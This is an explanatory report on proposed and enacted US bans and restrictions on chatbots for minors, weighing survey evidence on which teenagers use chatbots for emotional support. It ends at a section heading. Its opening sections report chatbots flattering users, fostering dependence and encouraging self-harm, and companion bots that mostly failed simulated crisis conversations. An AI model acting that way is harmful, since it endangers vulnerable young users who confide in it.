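# Which minors bear the costs of blanket chatbot bans

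## What would a ban on chatbots for minors take away?

A blanket ban on chatbots for minors bars everyone under a set age, usually 18, from using a chatbot, or one type of chatbot, for any purpose. These chatbots run on large language models, which write replies by predicting likely words from patterns in a vast body of text. They came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. American states began to pass laws on chatbots in 2025, after lawsuits and news reports linked several teenagers' suicides to chatbot conversations. Some restrictions come from companies. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025.

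Most American teenagers now use chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of 13-to-17-year-olds used chatbots and 28% did so daily or almost daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59%, while 9% used Character.AI. Pew also found that 12% of teenagers have turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. In a school of 1,000 pupils who matched these figures, a ban on every chatbot would affect 640, of whom about 120 had used one for support. A ban on Character.AI alone would affect 90. Even if all 90 used it for support, at least 30 of the 120 must have used another chatbot, most likely ChatGPT.

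### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, is one that a company builds or markets for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, handles many tasks, from homework to computer code, though people may also talk to it about their problems.

Companion chatbots differ from general-purpose ones in what their makers intended, but teenagers don't keep to the intended use. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13-to-17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and the favourite was ChatGPT, at 78%. In the United States, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found that 72% of teenagers of the same ages had used an AI companion, eight times the share that Pew found using Character.AI. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two organisations were almost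 certainly counting different things.

JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. It attributes the recorded harms, including emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, to language models that imitate empathy, agree too readily with users and keep conversations going. Every chatbot built on such a model has those traits to some degree, however the app is labeled, and the widely reported deaths followed conversations with ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. A law that covers only companions would therefore miss much of the risk.

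The same study contains good evidence on the other side. In 2025, researchers posed as adolescents in a health crisis (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault, drug use) and wrote to 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions. General-purpose chatbots replied appropriately more than 80% of the time and named a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% and 11.1% for companions. The researchers graded replies to simulated crises, so they did not measure how real teenagers fared, and companies have changed their models since. Still, the nearly fourfold difference in appropriate replies is large enough to suggest that companions do harm more often, even if both types can do the same sort of harm.

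A companion-only ban would block the products that did worst in the test but leave ChatGPT, which most teenagers use, available. A ban with a broader definition may block ChatGPT too, along with the chatbots that were more likely to direct a suicidal teenager to help. So a bill's definition of the chatbots it covers matters at least as much as whether it is called a ban, and companies know this. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology firms are trying to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

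### Bans, consent rules and design rules

By JCOTS's count, legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, and 16 states passed one. Ten of the bills that passed had provisions specifically for minors, partly because a White House executive order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child-safety protections. Most of the proposals regulate how chatbots behave, while some bar minors from using them and others let a parent decide.

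The main federal proposal for a ban is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The first draft required an account and an age check for every chatbot, and barred minors from a loosely defined class of "AI companions". The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), applies both the age check and the ban only to companions. Its rules on sexual content, on inducing minors to self-harm and on disclosing that the chatbot is a machine still apply to chatbots in general.

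Under the new definition, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and meets one of two tests. It meets the first if it shows persistent affection or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", and the second if it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Homework help on ChatGPT falls outside this definition. A 15-year-old who writes to ChatGPT every night about a parents' divorce is making emotional disclosures, but courts could disagree about whether the replies simulate a relationship. The text has no exception for minors whose parents approve.

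The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, finds the definition unclear at the margins. With fines now at $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the first draft, EFF expects some companies, especially small ones, to block younger users entirely rather than risk a wrong guess. This forecast comes from an opponent, but the incentive is real, since few companies earn anything like $250,000 from one teenager's conversations.

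GUARD has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026 but has not become law. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Senators hope to pass some online-safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill, but *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described a different measure in mid-November, one that would widen the right of child sexual exploitation victims to sue platforms.

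Minnesota's attempt shows how hard it is to define what a ban should cover. As introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1857* (2025) would have barred minors from chatbots "for recreational purposes". By April 2026 the sponsors had changed the wording, and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1857* (2026) would bar access "for conversational purposes", which on its face describes nearly everything a chatbot does. The text of the amended bill, the Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1857* (2026), also lists narrower behaviours, such as inviting emotional attachment and nudging the user to return for companionship. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *SF 1857* page shows a favourable committee report on 7 April and no recorded vote by the full Senate.

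Virginia's HB 635, a House bill that legislators sent to JCOTS for study, proposed a conditional ban. It would have barred minors from any companion chatbot *capable* of encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy or doing several other things. Because developers cannot predict every reply of a language model, it is hard to see which companion could pass that test, and the bill would probably have worked as a full ban.

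A parental consent rule has the same effect as a ban for teenagers whose parents refuse or who dare not ask them. The CHATBOT Act (*S. 4407*, 2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require family accounts for children and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) adds that a teenager's account would stay fixed at the most protective settings unless it was linked to a family account. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate with unanimous support, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, but the bill has not yet become law.

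Design rules let minors use chatbots but change what the chatbots can do with them. New York's is the strictest discussed here. *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18 but leaves the chatbot itself open to them, so the law only partly deserves its reputation as a ban. The state legislature finished work on the bill on 5 June (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

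Its reach is wide. The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language, apart from customer-service bots, internal business systems and narrow research or technical tools, so ChatGPT falls inside it. A 16-year-old in New York keeps ChatGPT, but in a cooler version than an adult gets:

- It may not claim human feelings, flatter the user, offer personal opinions or imply a relationship.
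- It may respond directly to what the teenager writes about feelings, but may not raise the subject unprompted.
- It may not draw on personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before.
- It may not produce sexually explicit material, promote self-harm or disordered eating, or encourage the teenager to keep the conversations secret.

Few people would object to the last item. The limit on memory is harder to judge. It probably makes attachment less likely, but it also forces a teenager who has struggled for weeks to explain everything again each night.

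The New York law also requires age assurance, which means establishing a user's age by any method, such as a typed birthdate, an identity document or an estimate from behaviour. A provider must check that a user is an adult before offering any of the twelve features, and it can accept a typed birthdate only as evidence that the user is a minor. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. A company that doubts it can keep flattery or opinions out of every reply could comply by refusing to serve minors, and the design rule would then have the same effect on them as a ban.

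California's rules are milder. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which JCOTS describes as a model for several other states, requires a protocol against suicidal content, bars sexually explicit conduct with known minors and obliges operators to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Levy reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, which requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the US House of Representatives passed its own package at the end of June. For chatbots, it would require disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, crisis resources and break reminders. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*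 reports that several senators have called the package "toothless". A Senate committee has advanced rival proposals.

As of early December 2026, neither GUARD nor Minnesota's bill is in force, and the New York law that comes closest to them regulates features. Because a ban is still undecided, there is reason to ask now what one would do.

### Over-restriction and under-protection

Any of these rules can fail a teenager in two ways. *Over-restriction* means denying a teenager a conversation that would have helped. For example, a 15-year-old who has told nobody about being bullied might want to practise telling a teacher, but keep quiet because the chatbot is blocked. *Under-protection* means allowing a harmful conversation, as when a 14-year-old asks how to hide skipped meals and the chatbot gives tips.

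A ban that nobody evaded would eliminate under-protection on the chatbots it covers, but it would also eliminate every helpful conversation minors would have had with them. Teenagers can get around many age checks, as JCOTS points out, so a real ban would leave some minors under-protected and still cut others off from helpful conversations. The main alternative is a context-sensitive teen policy, which lets minors in and varies the chatbot's behaviour with age, topic and signs of danger. OpenAI already does something similar voluntarily. It estimates from usage which users are under 18, gives them a restricted version and runs automated scans for severe distress. New York's law is less tailored and applies the same twelve limits to an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. A policy applied conversation by conversation will sometimes be too strict or too lenient, and the case for it depends on how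 often that happens and which minors it affects.

People on both sides of the argument tend to speak of children in general. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects blanket bans and wants safeguards that do not cut children off from beneficial tools. According to the GUARD Act's findings, companions can exploit "the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". JCOTS, which recommends limits on design for Virginia, argues that severe harm to some individuals justifies legislation before anyone has proved an effect on the whole population. These claims can all be true. The American Psychological Association, in guidance that JCOTS quotes, warns that adolescents may react to the same content in very different ways, for reasons that include social isolation,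 trauma and mental health.

A ban would remove both the benefits and the harms of chatbots, and neither is likely to be spread evenly among the 64% of teenagers who use them. If the teenagers who benefit most are not the ones who are harmed, a ban protects one group by taking a benefit away from the other. If they are the same teenagers, a ban leaves them better off only if the harms outweigh the benefits.

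## Which teenagers turn to chatbots for support?

Pew found that 12% of American 13-to-17-year-olds overall have asked a chatbot for emotional support or advice. A ban would take that support only from the teenagers who use it, though their use doesn't prove that it helps. Several large surveys from 2025 describe these users, but most of them mix minors with adults up to 21 or 24. Their findings also conflict on poor, rural and isolated teenagers, the groups for whom a chatbot might seem most likely to fill a gap in support.

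### Age, sex and contact with a doctor

The most carefully documented survey comes from RAND, an American research organisation. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) invited 1,727 members of a standing national panel, aged 12 to 21, to answer questions in November 2025. They received 1,009 responses, which they weighted to match the national population. After weighting, 19.2% said they had at some point turned to a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The paper calls this "mental health advice", which sounds more clinical than the question was, since a pupil who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count.

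Including adults raises the figure. It was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, who make up two-fifths of the weighted sample, which implies about 16% among those aged 12 to 17. That is roughly consistent with Pew's 12%, given that the two surveys worded their questions differently.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that use rose by more than 40% in a year, from 13.1%. The earlier figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,058 people of the same ages in February and March 2025, so the gap between the surveys was closer to nine months. The same subtraction on the earlier survey gives about 8% for minors, so their rate roughly doubled, while the rate for young adults rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%.

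However, the growth was in occasional use. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, and these monthly users went from 8.6% to 8.2% of everyone surveyed. Some of the change may be an artefact, since the second questionnaire added "stressed" to the list of feelings and the first reached only 147 people aged 18 to 21. If the figures are accurate, a ban at the end of 2025 would have affected about twice as many minors as one at the start of the year, but many of the new users sought advice only occasionally.

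Girls and young women almost certainly use chatbots this way more than boys and young men do, but the difference could be modest or large. McBain and colleagues found that 25.0% of girls and young women did, compared with 57 of 423 boys and young men (13.5%). The odds of use, meaning the number of users divided by the number of non-users, were therefore about one to three for the female group and one to six for the male group. After adjustment for age, race, region and the other characteristics the survey recorded, the female odds were 2.10 times the male odds (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.23).

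Age made a bigger difference. Teenagers aged 15 to 17 had 2.84 times the odds of those aged 12 to 14, and 18-to-21-year-olds had 3.65 times the odds of that youngest group. *Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (Myers, Kouros and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a late-2025 survey of 2,458 American pupils aged 11 to 18 on eight school campuses. Pupils in grades six to eight, typically aged 11 to 13, used chatbots for "socioemotional support" more often than older pupils did.

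Both results may be right. Socioemotional support looks like a much broader category than RAND's, since 49.5% reported it while only 21% had shared mental health concerns with a chatbot. It probably includes many everyday problems with friends. Eight campuses can't represent the whole country, but Myers and colleagues heard from more than 900 pupils in the younger grades, while RAND heard from only 232 people aged 12 to 14. It would be rash to assume from RAND's numbers that 12-year-olds would lose little from a ban.

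In RAND's survey, 27.7% of respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had also asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the rest (adjusted odds ratio 1.89, interval 1.18 to 3.03). One would expect the reverse if chatbots mainly served young people who cannot get care.

The most likely explanation is that people who see a doctor about their mood tend to be in worse shape than people who don't, so they look for help in more places. RAND did not ask about diagnoses, so it could not settle the matter by comparing equally distressed 15-year-olds with and without a therapist. About a fifth of the sample had talked to a physician, and they make up only roughly 30% of those who asked a chatbot. Some of the other 70% did not need a doctor, and some presumably had no way to see one.

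Only 36.7% of users had told anyone that they turned to chatbots for support; 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference in disclosure between the sexes, age groups or races, but with 184 users in the analysis, they could only have detected a large one. If a ban cut off a teenager who relied on these conversations, the adults nearby would mostly be unaware that the teenager had lost this support. A parent who refused consent under a rule like the CHATBOT Act would usually not know that the refusal also cut off emotional support.

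### Young people with nobody to turn to

Two surveys asked young people about their relationships and their use of AI. Both found that isolated young people, meaning those who report few or no people to turn to, were among the heaviest users and also among those who avoid AI.

Surgo Health, a company that studies why people behave as they do about their health, ran one of them with two nonprofits. It interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, online and by telephone, in October and November 2025. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) announced the results, which sort respondents into six segments by how they use AI and how they are faring:

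- *Thriving Light-Touch Pragmatists* (32%) have good support from other people and keep AI at arm's length.
- *High-Hope, High-Use Skill-Builders* (10%) use it heavily, and optimistically, for learning and making things.
- *Curious Low-Concern Learners* (10%) are confident, socially settled and use it to explore.
- *Low-Use Anxious Skeptics* (10%) are distressed, distrust AI and mostly avoid it. LGBTQ+ youth were more likely to be in this segment.
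- *Emotionally Entangled Superusers* (9%) are emotionally vulnerable and turn to AI for connection and coping when the people around them fall short.
- *Worried Strivers* (7%) feel under heavy pressure and see AI as a threat to their future.

The superusers are 9% of everyone aged 13 to 24, and about 11.5% of those who use AI. The six segments add up to 78%, and the remaining 22% are the 21% who have never used AI and the 1% who don't know what AI tools are. Press reports have misstated the 9%, including MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, which gives it as a share of young people who use AI.

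MindSite News also reports that bullied respondents were 3.6 times as likely as others to be emotionally entangled superusers. Young people who faced discrimination, money trouble or weak support from family and community were also more likely than others to rely on AI emotionally. Some of this follows from how Surgo defined the segment, since its description already includes emotional vulnerability and weak support. At least two-thirds of bullied young people are not superusers. The overall rate is 9%, so the rate among those who were not bullied is at most 9%, and the rate among the bullied is at most 3.6 times that, or about 32%.

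Surgo's second report covers the respondents who used AI for help with a mental health struggle, but sources differ on how many there were. According to The Jed Foundation, they were 12% of the young people who reported struggles. Shums Alikhan, who led the study, told Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?* that they were 12% of the whole sample. That would be about 160 people, and the foundation's version implies fewer. With so few respondents, any comparison between groups of them is rough.

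They reported more barriers to professional care than others, including cost, lack of support from caregivers and not knowing that help existed. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 46% had told a parent or caregiver they needed help but had not received support. About a third used AI in place of professional care. These respondents were two and a half times as likely not to have known that they could get professional help.

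Alikhan told Hepburn that younger respondents, boys, Black and Hispanic youth and those in financial hardship "may be more likely" to use AI as a substitute for care. The sample included perhaps fifty such users, so the finding is tentative. If the pattern holds, it matters for a ban because these teenagers differ from the typical user RAND describes. A ban would interrupt more conversations for girls and older teenagers, who ask chatbots for support more often, but the boys and younger teenagers who do ask may be more likely to have no other support.

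Few of these conversations seem to take place on companion chatbots. In Surgo's survey, 69% of those seeking mental health support used only general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and another 21% combined them with tools made for mental health. *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), by the online-safety organisation Netsafe, surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, nearly all of them under 18. It found that 30% had used AI for personal advice or emotional support, about six in ten of them only once or twice, and only 2.6% had used a companion chatbot. The respondents were volunteers and 70% were female, so the 30% is probably high for New Zealand as a whole, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two figures. A ban that covered only companion chatbots would therefore not affect most support-seeking.

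The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection, ran the other survey, questioning 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a report it published in March 2026. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* describes four clusters of respondents. About 28% rarely or never use AI, and 39% use it as a practical tool. Another 18% use it for personal and emotional support, such as venting after a bad day, and 15% talk to AI characters in a more intimate, companion-like way. Rithm then divided the clusters into nine "portraits" according to respondents' relationships with other people.

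The support cluster contains two portraits, "social processors" and "private processors". Both work through their feelings with AI, and a survey that asks only how often people use chatbots can't tell them apart. Most social processors say they always have someone to turn to in person, but only 7% of private processors do, according to *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* by Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study. Private processors are also more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more. "Always" is a demanding standard, and the other 93% must include many who usually have someone. Even so, a ban would take one of several outlets from a social processor, and perhaps the main one from a private processor.

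Both kinds say they have plenty of friends. Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that the size of a person's social circle, and even loneliness, barely predict dependent use of AI. Stronger predictors are feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself and feeling that there is no one to turn to. A 24-year-old in the study had gone back to AI after noticing that people were tired of hearing the same complaint. Rajesh concludes that the driver "is not necessarily isolation", but this is true only if isolation means having few friends. A 15-year-old with a busy social life but nobody to tell about a panic attack is also isolated, and this is the kind of isolation that matters when a chatbot is no longer available.

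Some poorly connected teenagers get no support from chatbots at all. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* reports that the cluster of non-users is the most socially isolated in the study, with raised levels of loneliness, anxiety and sadness. This is especially true of "AI non-participants", who don't know how to use AI or can't see what it would do for them, and who make up 45% of the cluster, or about 13% of the sample. Another such group is the "brave faces", who make up about half of the practical cluster, or roughly 20% of the sample. They use AI for information and tasks, have weaker ties than the other half of the cluster, and are more than twice as likely to feel like a burden.

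Together these two portraits cover about a third of respondents, while the whole support cluster, including social processors, covers 18%. So a large share of the poorly connected young people in Rithm's survey, quite possibly most, were not getting emotional support from a chatbot. A ban would not take away support they were already getting, though it would close off an option some might have tried later. These are correlations from one point in time. Rithm also does not give separate figures for minors, so the proportions may differ for 14-year-olds.

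Recent events in a person's life also seem to matter. Alison Lee, who led the research, told The 74 that story after story began with a single acute moment of need. One young woman's first question to a chatbot was whether she was unlovable, because nobody had asked her to Homecoming. If that is typical, a ban would also affect some teenagers who don't use chatbots for support now but will soon want to.

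### Vulnerable children and children in trouble

The best evidence on children with disabilities and special needs comes from Britain. For its 2025 report *Me, myself and AI*, the online-safety charity Internet Matters surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May that year. It classed 188 of them as vulnerable because they had a formal plan or other school support for special educational needs, or a physical or mental health condition that required professional help.

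Vulnerable children were somewhat more likely than other children to use chatbots (71% against 62%). They were nearly three times as likely to use Character.AI (17% against 6%), and 6% of them used Replika, compared with 1% of other children. Among vulnerable children who used chatbots, 50% said it felt like talking to a friend and 23% said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to, compared with 35% and 12% of all users.

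Those last two comparisons understate the gap, because "all users" includes the vulnerable children. The report's figures, which cover about 133 vulnerable children and 503 others who used chatbots, imply that about 31% of the others said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of the vulnerable children. They also imply that about 9% of the others had no one else to speak to, compared with 23% of the vulnerable children. With 133 children in the smaller group, sampling error could shift these percentages by several points, but it couldn't plausibly erase the gaps.

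Vulnerability is also a poor stand-in for need. About 31 vulnerable children and 46 others used a chatbot because they had no one else, so about three-fifths of these children had no recorded special need or health condition. Even if a policy could make an exception for vulnerable children, it would miss most of the children who had no one else. The category is also broad, covering both a child who gets extra help with reading and a child being treated for depression, so we can't tell from it whether disabled children or those with mental health conditions account for the difference between vulnerable children and others.

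A child can feel that a chatbot is like a friend without asking it for help, so the 50% figure doesn't show how many children seek emotional help. When Internet Matters asked British child users in early 2025 why they talked to chatbots, 23% said they were seeking advice, on matters ranging from clothes to mental health, and fewer than one in ten gave emotional help or therapy as a reason. Some children may seek emotional help without thinking of it in those terms.

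In *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026), Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17. About 27% had had an online sexual interaction, and 15% of those had confided in a chatbot or sought its guidance afterwards. Among children who had been bullied or made to feel uncomfortable online, 7% had done so.

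Fifteen percent of 27% is about 4% of all the children surveyed, or some forty individuals. The finding compares two kinds of bad experience but doesn't include children who had neither, so it doesn't show that children with sexual experiences online use chatbots for support more than their peers in general. It does show that some children go to a chatbot when they have such an experience. Thorn acknowledges that the survey doesn't directly show why, and suggests that a chatbot may feel private and nonjudgmental. Embarrassment is a reasonable guess, since nearly half of the children who told nobody about an online sexual interaction cited embarrassment and fear of judgment.

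Surgo found that bullied young people are more likely than others to become heavy emotional users of AI, but only a small minority of children, the 7%, go to a chatbot about a particular episode. Although the surveys cover different ages and topics, both suggest that most victims of bullying don't turn to a chatbot about it.

### Money and ethnicity

The surveys don't show that poorer teenagers use chatbots more, even though they are less likely to be able to afford a therapist. McBain and colleagues, in their earlier survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, found no significant difference in use for mental health advice by parents' education, which is a fair proxy for family income. In Rithm's sample, The 74 reports, young people from low-income households were only about a third as likely as others to engage with AI. Yet 21% of them felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of high-income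 youth, and only 34% felt a strong sense of belonging at school, compared with 62%.

Surgo's data point slightly the other way. Vilcarino reports that 12% of respondents in financial difficulty were emotionally entangled superusers, compared with 9% overall. In a sample of 1,340, a three-point gap for a subgroup could easily be chance. AI users whose families received government assistance were more likely to be skill-builders, one of the more contented segments.

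These results fit together if poverty keeps many young people away from AI and leaves those who do use it with fewer alternatives, as Alikhan's remark about substitution would suggest. If so, a ban would affect fewer poor teenagers than rich ones, but each poor teenager affected would lose more. Nobody has tested this directly, and the only evidence for the larger loss comes from the few substitute users Surgo found.

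Two surveys suggest that Black youth use chatbots for support more often than white youth do. RAND found no sign that Black youth were more likely ever to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.40 to 1.55), but among those who had asked, Black users had 5.45 times the odds of doing so at least monthly. That estimate would deserve little weight on its own, because it depends on 16 Black users and its interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66, and McBain and colleagues call for a follow-up. However, Surgo independently found that 18% of Black respondents aged 13 to 24 used AI daily or weekly for emotional support, compared with 6% of white respondents.

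So Black youth probably use chatbots for support more often, and a teenager who does so every week loses more conversations to a ban than one who tried it once. Surgo found that Black AI users were more likely than others to be optimistic skill-builders, so their more frequent use shouldn't be read as a sign of trouble. Hispanic AI users were more likely than others to be emotionally entangled superusers. Yet RAND found no significant difference between Hispanic and white youth, either in ever asking for advice (an odds ratio of 1.27) or in asking monthly (2.20, with an interval from 0.93 to 5.20). The monthly result is suggestive, and a larger sample might confirm it.

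RAND found higher use among respondents of "other" races, whose odds of use were 2.50 times those of white respondents. In RAND's earlier survey, that category combined Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American respondents. The later result comes from only 17 users and can't show which of these communities had higher use.

### Rural teenagers

Rural teenagers are often described as having nowhere else to go, with some justification. Crisis Text Line (2026), a US text-based support service, reports that 63% of the rural people who texted it said they did because they had no one else to talk to, and that rural suicide rates are more than 50% higher than those in large urban areas. Alikhan told Hepburn that Southern states stand out for shortages of psychiatrists, psychologists and school mental health staff, and that young people there turn to generative AI as a result.

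The last step is an inference because Surgo did not break down its AI results by state, as Alikhan said in the same interview. RAND compared regions and found that use was not significantly higher in the South than in the Northeast, Midwest or West.

RAND also compared respondents by where they lived, using postcodes and the US Department of Agriculture's classification of commuting areas. Of 132 respondents outside metropolitan areas, 22 (17%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 162 of 860 (19%) in metropolitan areas. After adjustment, metropolitan residents had 1.09 times the odds of those elsewhere, with an interval from 0.57 to 2.08, so rural odds could be anything from half to 1.75 times the metropolitan odds. The survey found no sign of higher use in rural areas, but it is too small to rule it out. The estimate for monthly use was also higher for metropolitan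 residents, but even more uncertain.

Rural teenagers might not use chatbots for support more than other teenagers do. Hopelab's *Research Reveals Rural Young People Face Unique Digital Mental Health Challenges* found that rural young people engaged less with digital mental health tools, and attributed this to poor internet connections, stigma, lack of parental support and worries about privacy in small communities. Among its respondents, 75% of those in rural areas used social media daily, compared with 85% in suburbs and cities. Crisis Text Line also notes that rural young people are less likely to use online therapy and mental health apps, even when they have moderate to severe symptoms.

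A shortage of therapists pushes teenagers towards chatbots, while a poor internet connection or a fear of being found out discourages them. These effects may roughly cancel out. A chatbot is more private than a small-town counsellor and needs less bandwidth than a video call, so it could avoid some of the problems that limited earlier tools, but this is a guess that no survey has confirmed. A rural teenager who does rely on a chatbot would plausibly find it harder to replace, but there is no direct evidence that rural teenagers as a group rely on chatbots more.

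### What the surveys support, group by group

In the table, "measured" means a survey found higher use for support or companionship in the group. "Inferred" means the claim depends on indirect evidence, and "contradicted" means at least one survey found evidence against it.

| Group | Higher use? | Evidence and ages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | Measured | 25.0% of females had asked for advice, about twice the odds of males, at 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues) |
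| Older teenagers | Measured, but contradicted for everyday support | Use rises with age from 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues); younger pupils use more socioemotional support at 11 to 18 (Myers and colleagues) |
| Those who recently talked to a physician about mental health | Measured | 27.7% against about 17%, at 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues) |
| Bullied youth | Measured for heavy emotional use | 3.6 times as likely to be superusers, at 13 to 24 (MindSite News) |
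| Youth with few people to turn to | Measured for some, contradicted for others | Private processors rely on AI, but non-users are the most isolated cluster, at 13 to 24 (Freeland Fisher; Spark & Stitch Institute) |
| Children with special needs or a health condition | Measured for companionship | 23% of users have no one else to speak to, against about 9% of other users, at 9 to 17 in the UK (Internet Matters) |
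| Children after an online sexual interaction | Inferred | 15% sought a chatbot's guidance, with no comparison to children without such an experience, at 9 to 17 (Thorn) |
| Black youth | Measured for frequency only | 18% against 6% of white youth use AI weekly or daily for emotional support, at 13 to 24 (Vilcarino) |
| Hispanic youth | Measured in one survey, not found in another | More often superusers among AI users at 13 to 24 (The Jed Foundation); no significant difference at 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues) |
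| Poorer youth | Contradicted | About a third as likely to engage with AI at all, at 13 to 24 (The 74) |
| Rural youth | Inferred | 17% against 19% in metropolitan areas, no significant difference, at 12 to 21 (McBain and colleagues) |

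## Do LGBTQ teenagers rely on chatbots more than their peers?

LGBTQ teenagers as a group probably don't rely on chatbots more than their peers, although transgender teenagers may be an exception. People understandably assume otherwise, because LGBTQ teenagers report more distress than their peers and have long gone online for help with it. Hopelab (2024), a nonprofit that studies young people's mental health, found that 44% of LGBTQ+ people aged 14 to 22 had tried online therapy, compared with 23% of their straight, cisgender (not transgender) peers. It also found that 91% had looked up behavioural health topics online, compared with 61% of those peers.

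In *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ adults who used chatbots for their mental health. The LGBTQ+ participants relied on chatbots, probably because they lacked support elsewhere. The paper attributed this lack of support to discrimination, which technical improvements would not fix. Because everyone in the study already used chatbots, it couldn't show whether LGBTQ people use them more often than others. It also included no minors and predates the controversies over AI that have since put many young LGBTQ people off it.

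### A group with many abstainers

Rithm's survey of Americans aged 13 to 24 is the strongest evidence against the assumption that LGBTQ teenagers rely on chatbots more than their peers. Groos reports in *It’s there when people aren’t* that 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents were "conscious abstainers", who choose not to use AI because of their values, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. LGBTQ+ respondents also had the lowest rates of nearly every risky use Rithm measured, including dependence, emotional reliance and letting AI displace people. The one exception was that they were more likely to hide their use.

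This is surprising because LGBTQ+ respondents were also more anxious and more likely to feel like a burden or to feel that they had no one to turn to. Those last two feelings predict dependent use in Rithm's sample as a whole, so something else must be reducing it among LGBTQ+ respondents.

Surgo's survey of the same age group found a similar pattern. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 47% had either never used AI or belonged to the segment of anxious sceptics who mostly avoid it, compared with 31% of the whole sample.

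Researcher Will Liem saw this attitude form while running an advisory council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ+ teenagers on a private Discord server. Liem told Groos that the original plan was to build a custom AI tool with the teenagers, many of whom were keen. During 2025, they read about AI's environmental impact, the labour behind it and the ethics of its training data, and many began to resist. One aspiring artist avoids AI so as not to support "the death of human creativity". Liem thinks they resisted because teenagers whom institutions have treated badly learn early to ask who benefits from a system and who gets hurt. That fits the survey results, though teenagers who volunteer for such a council are probably more politically engaged than most.

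How much a ban would harm LGBTQ+ teenagers depends on the two-thirds who don't consciously abstain from AI, and Rithm's results on them are harder to interpret. Groos doesn't specify whether the rates of risky use cover all respondents or only those who use AI. Suppose they cover everyone, and that 20% of non-abstainers in both groups rely on AI emotionally. The overall rate would then be 13.2% for the LGBTQ+ group (20% of 66%) and 17.3% for the others (20% of 86.5%). The LGBTQ+ group would show less reliance even though its non-abstainers relied on AI just as much. They would have to be about 1.3 times as likely as other non-abstainers to rely on it for the overall rates to match.

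Rithm gives good evidence that LGBTQ+ young people as a whole rely on AI less than their peers do, but weaker evidence about those who use it.

### The Trevor Project's 40%

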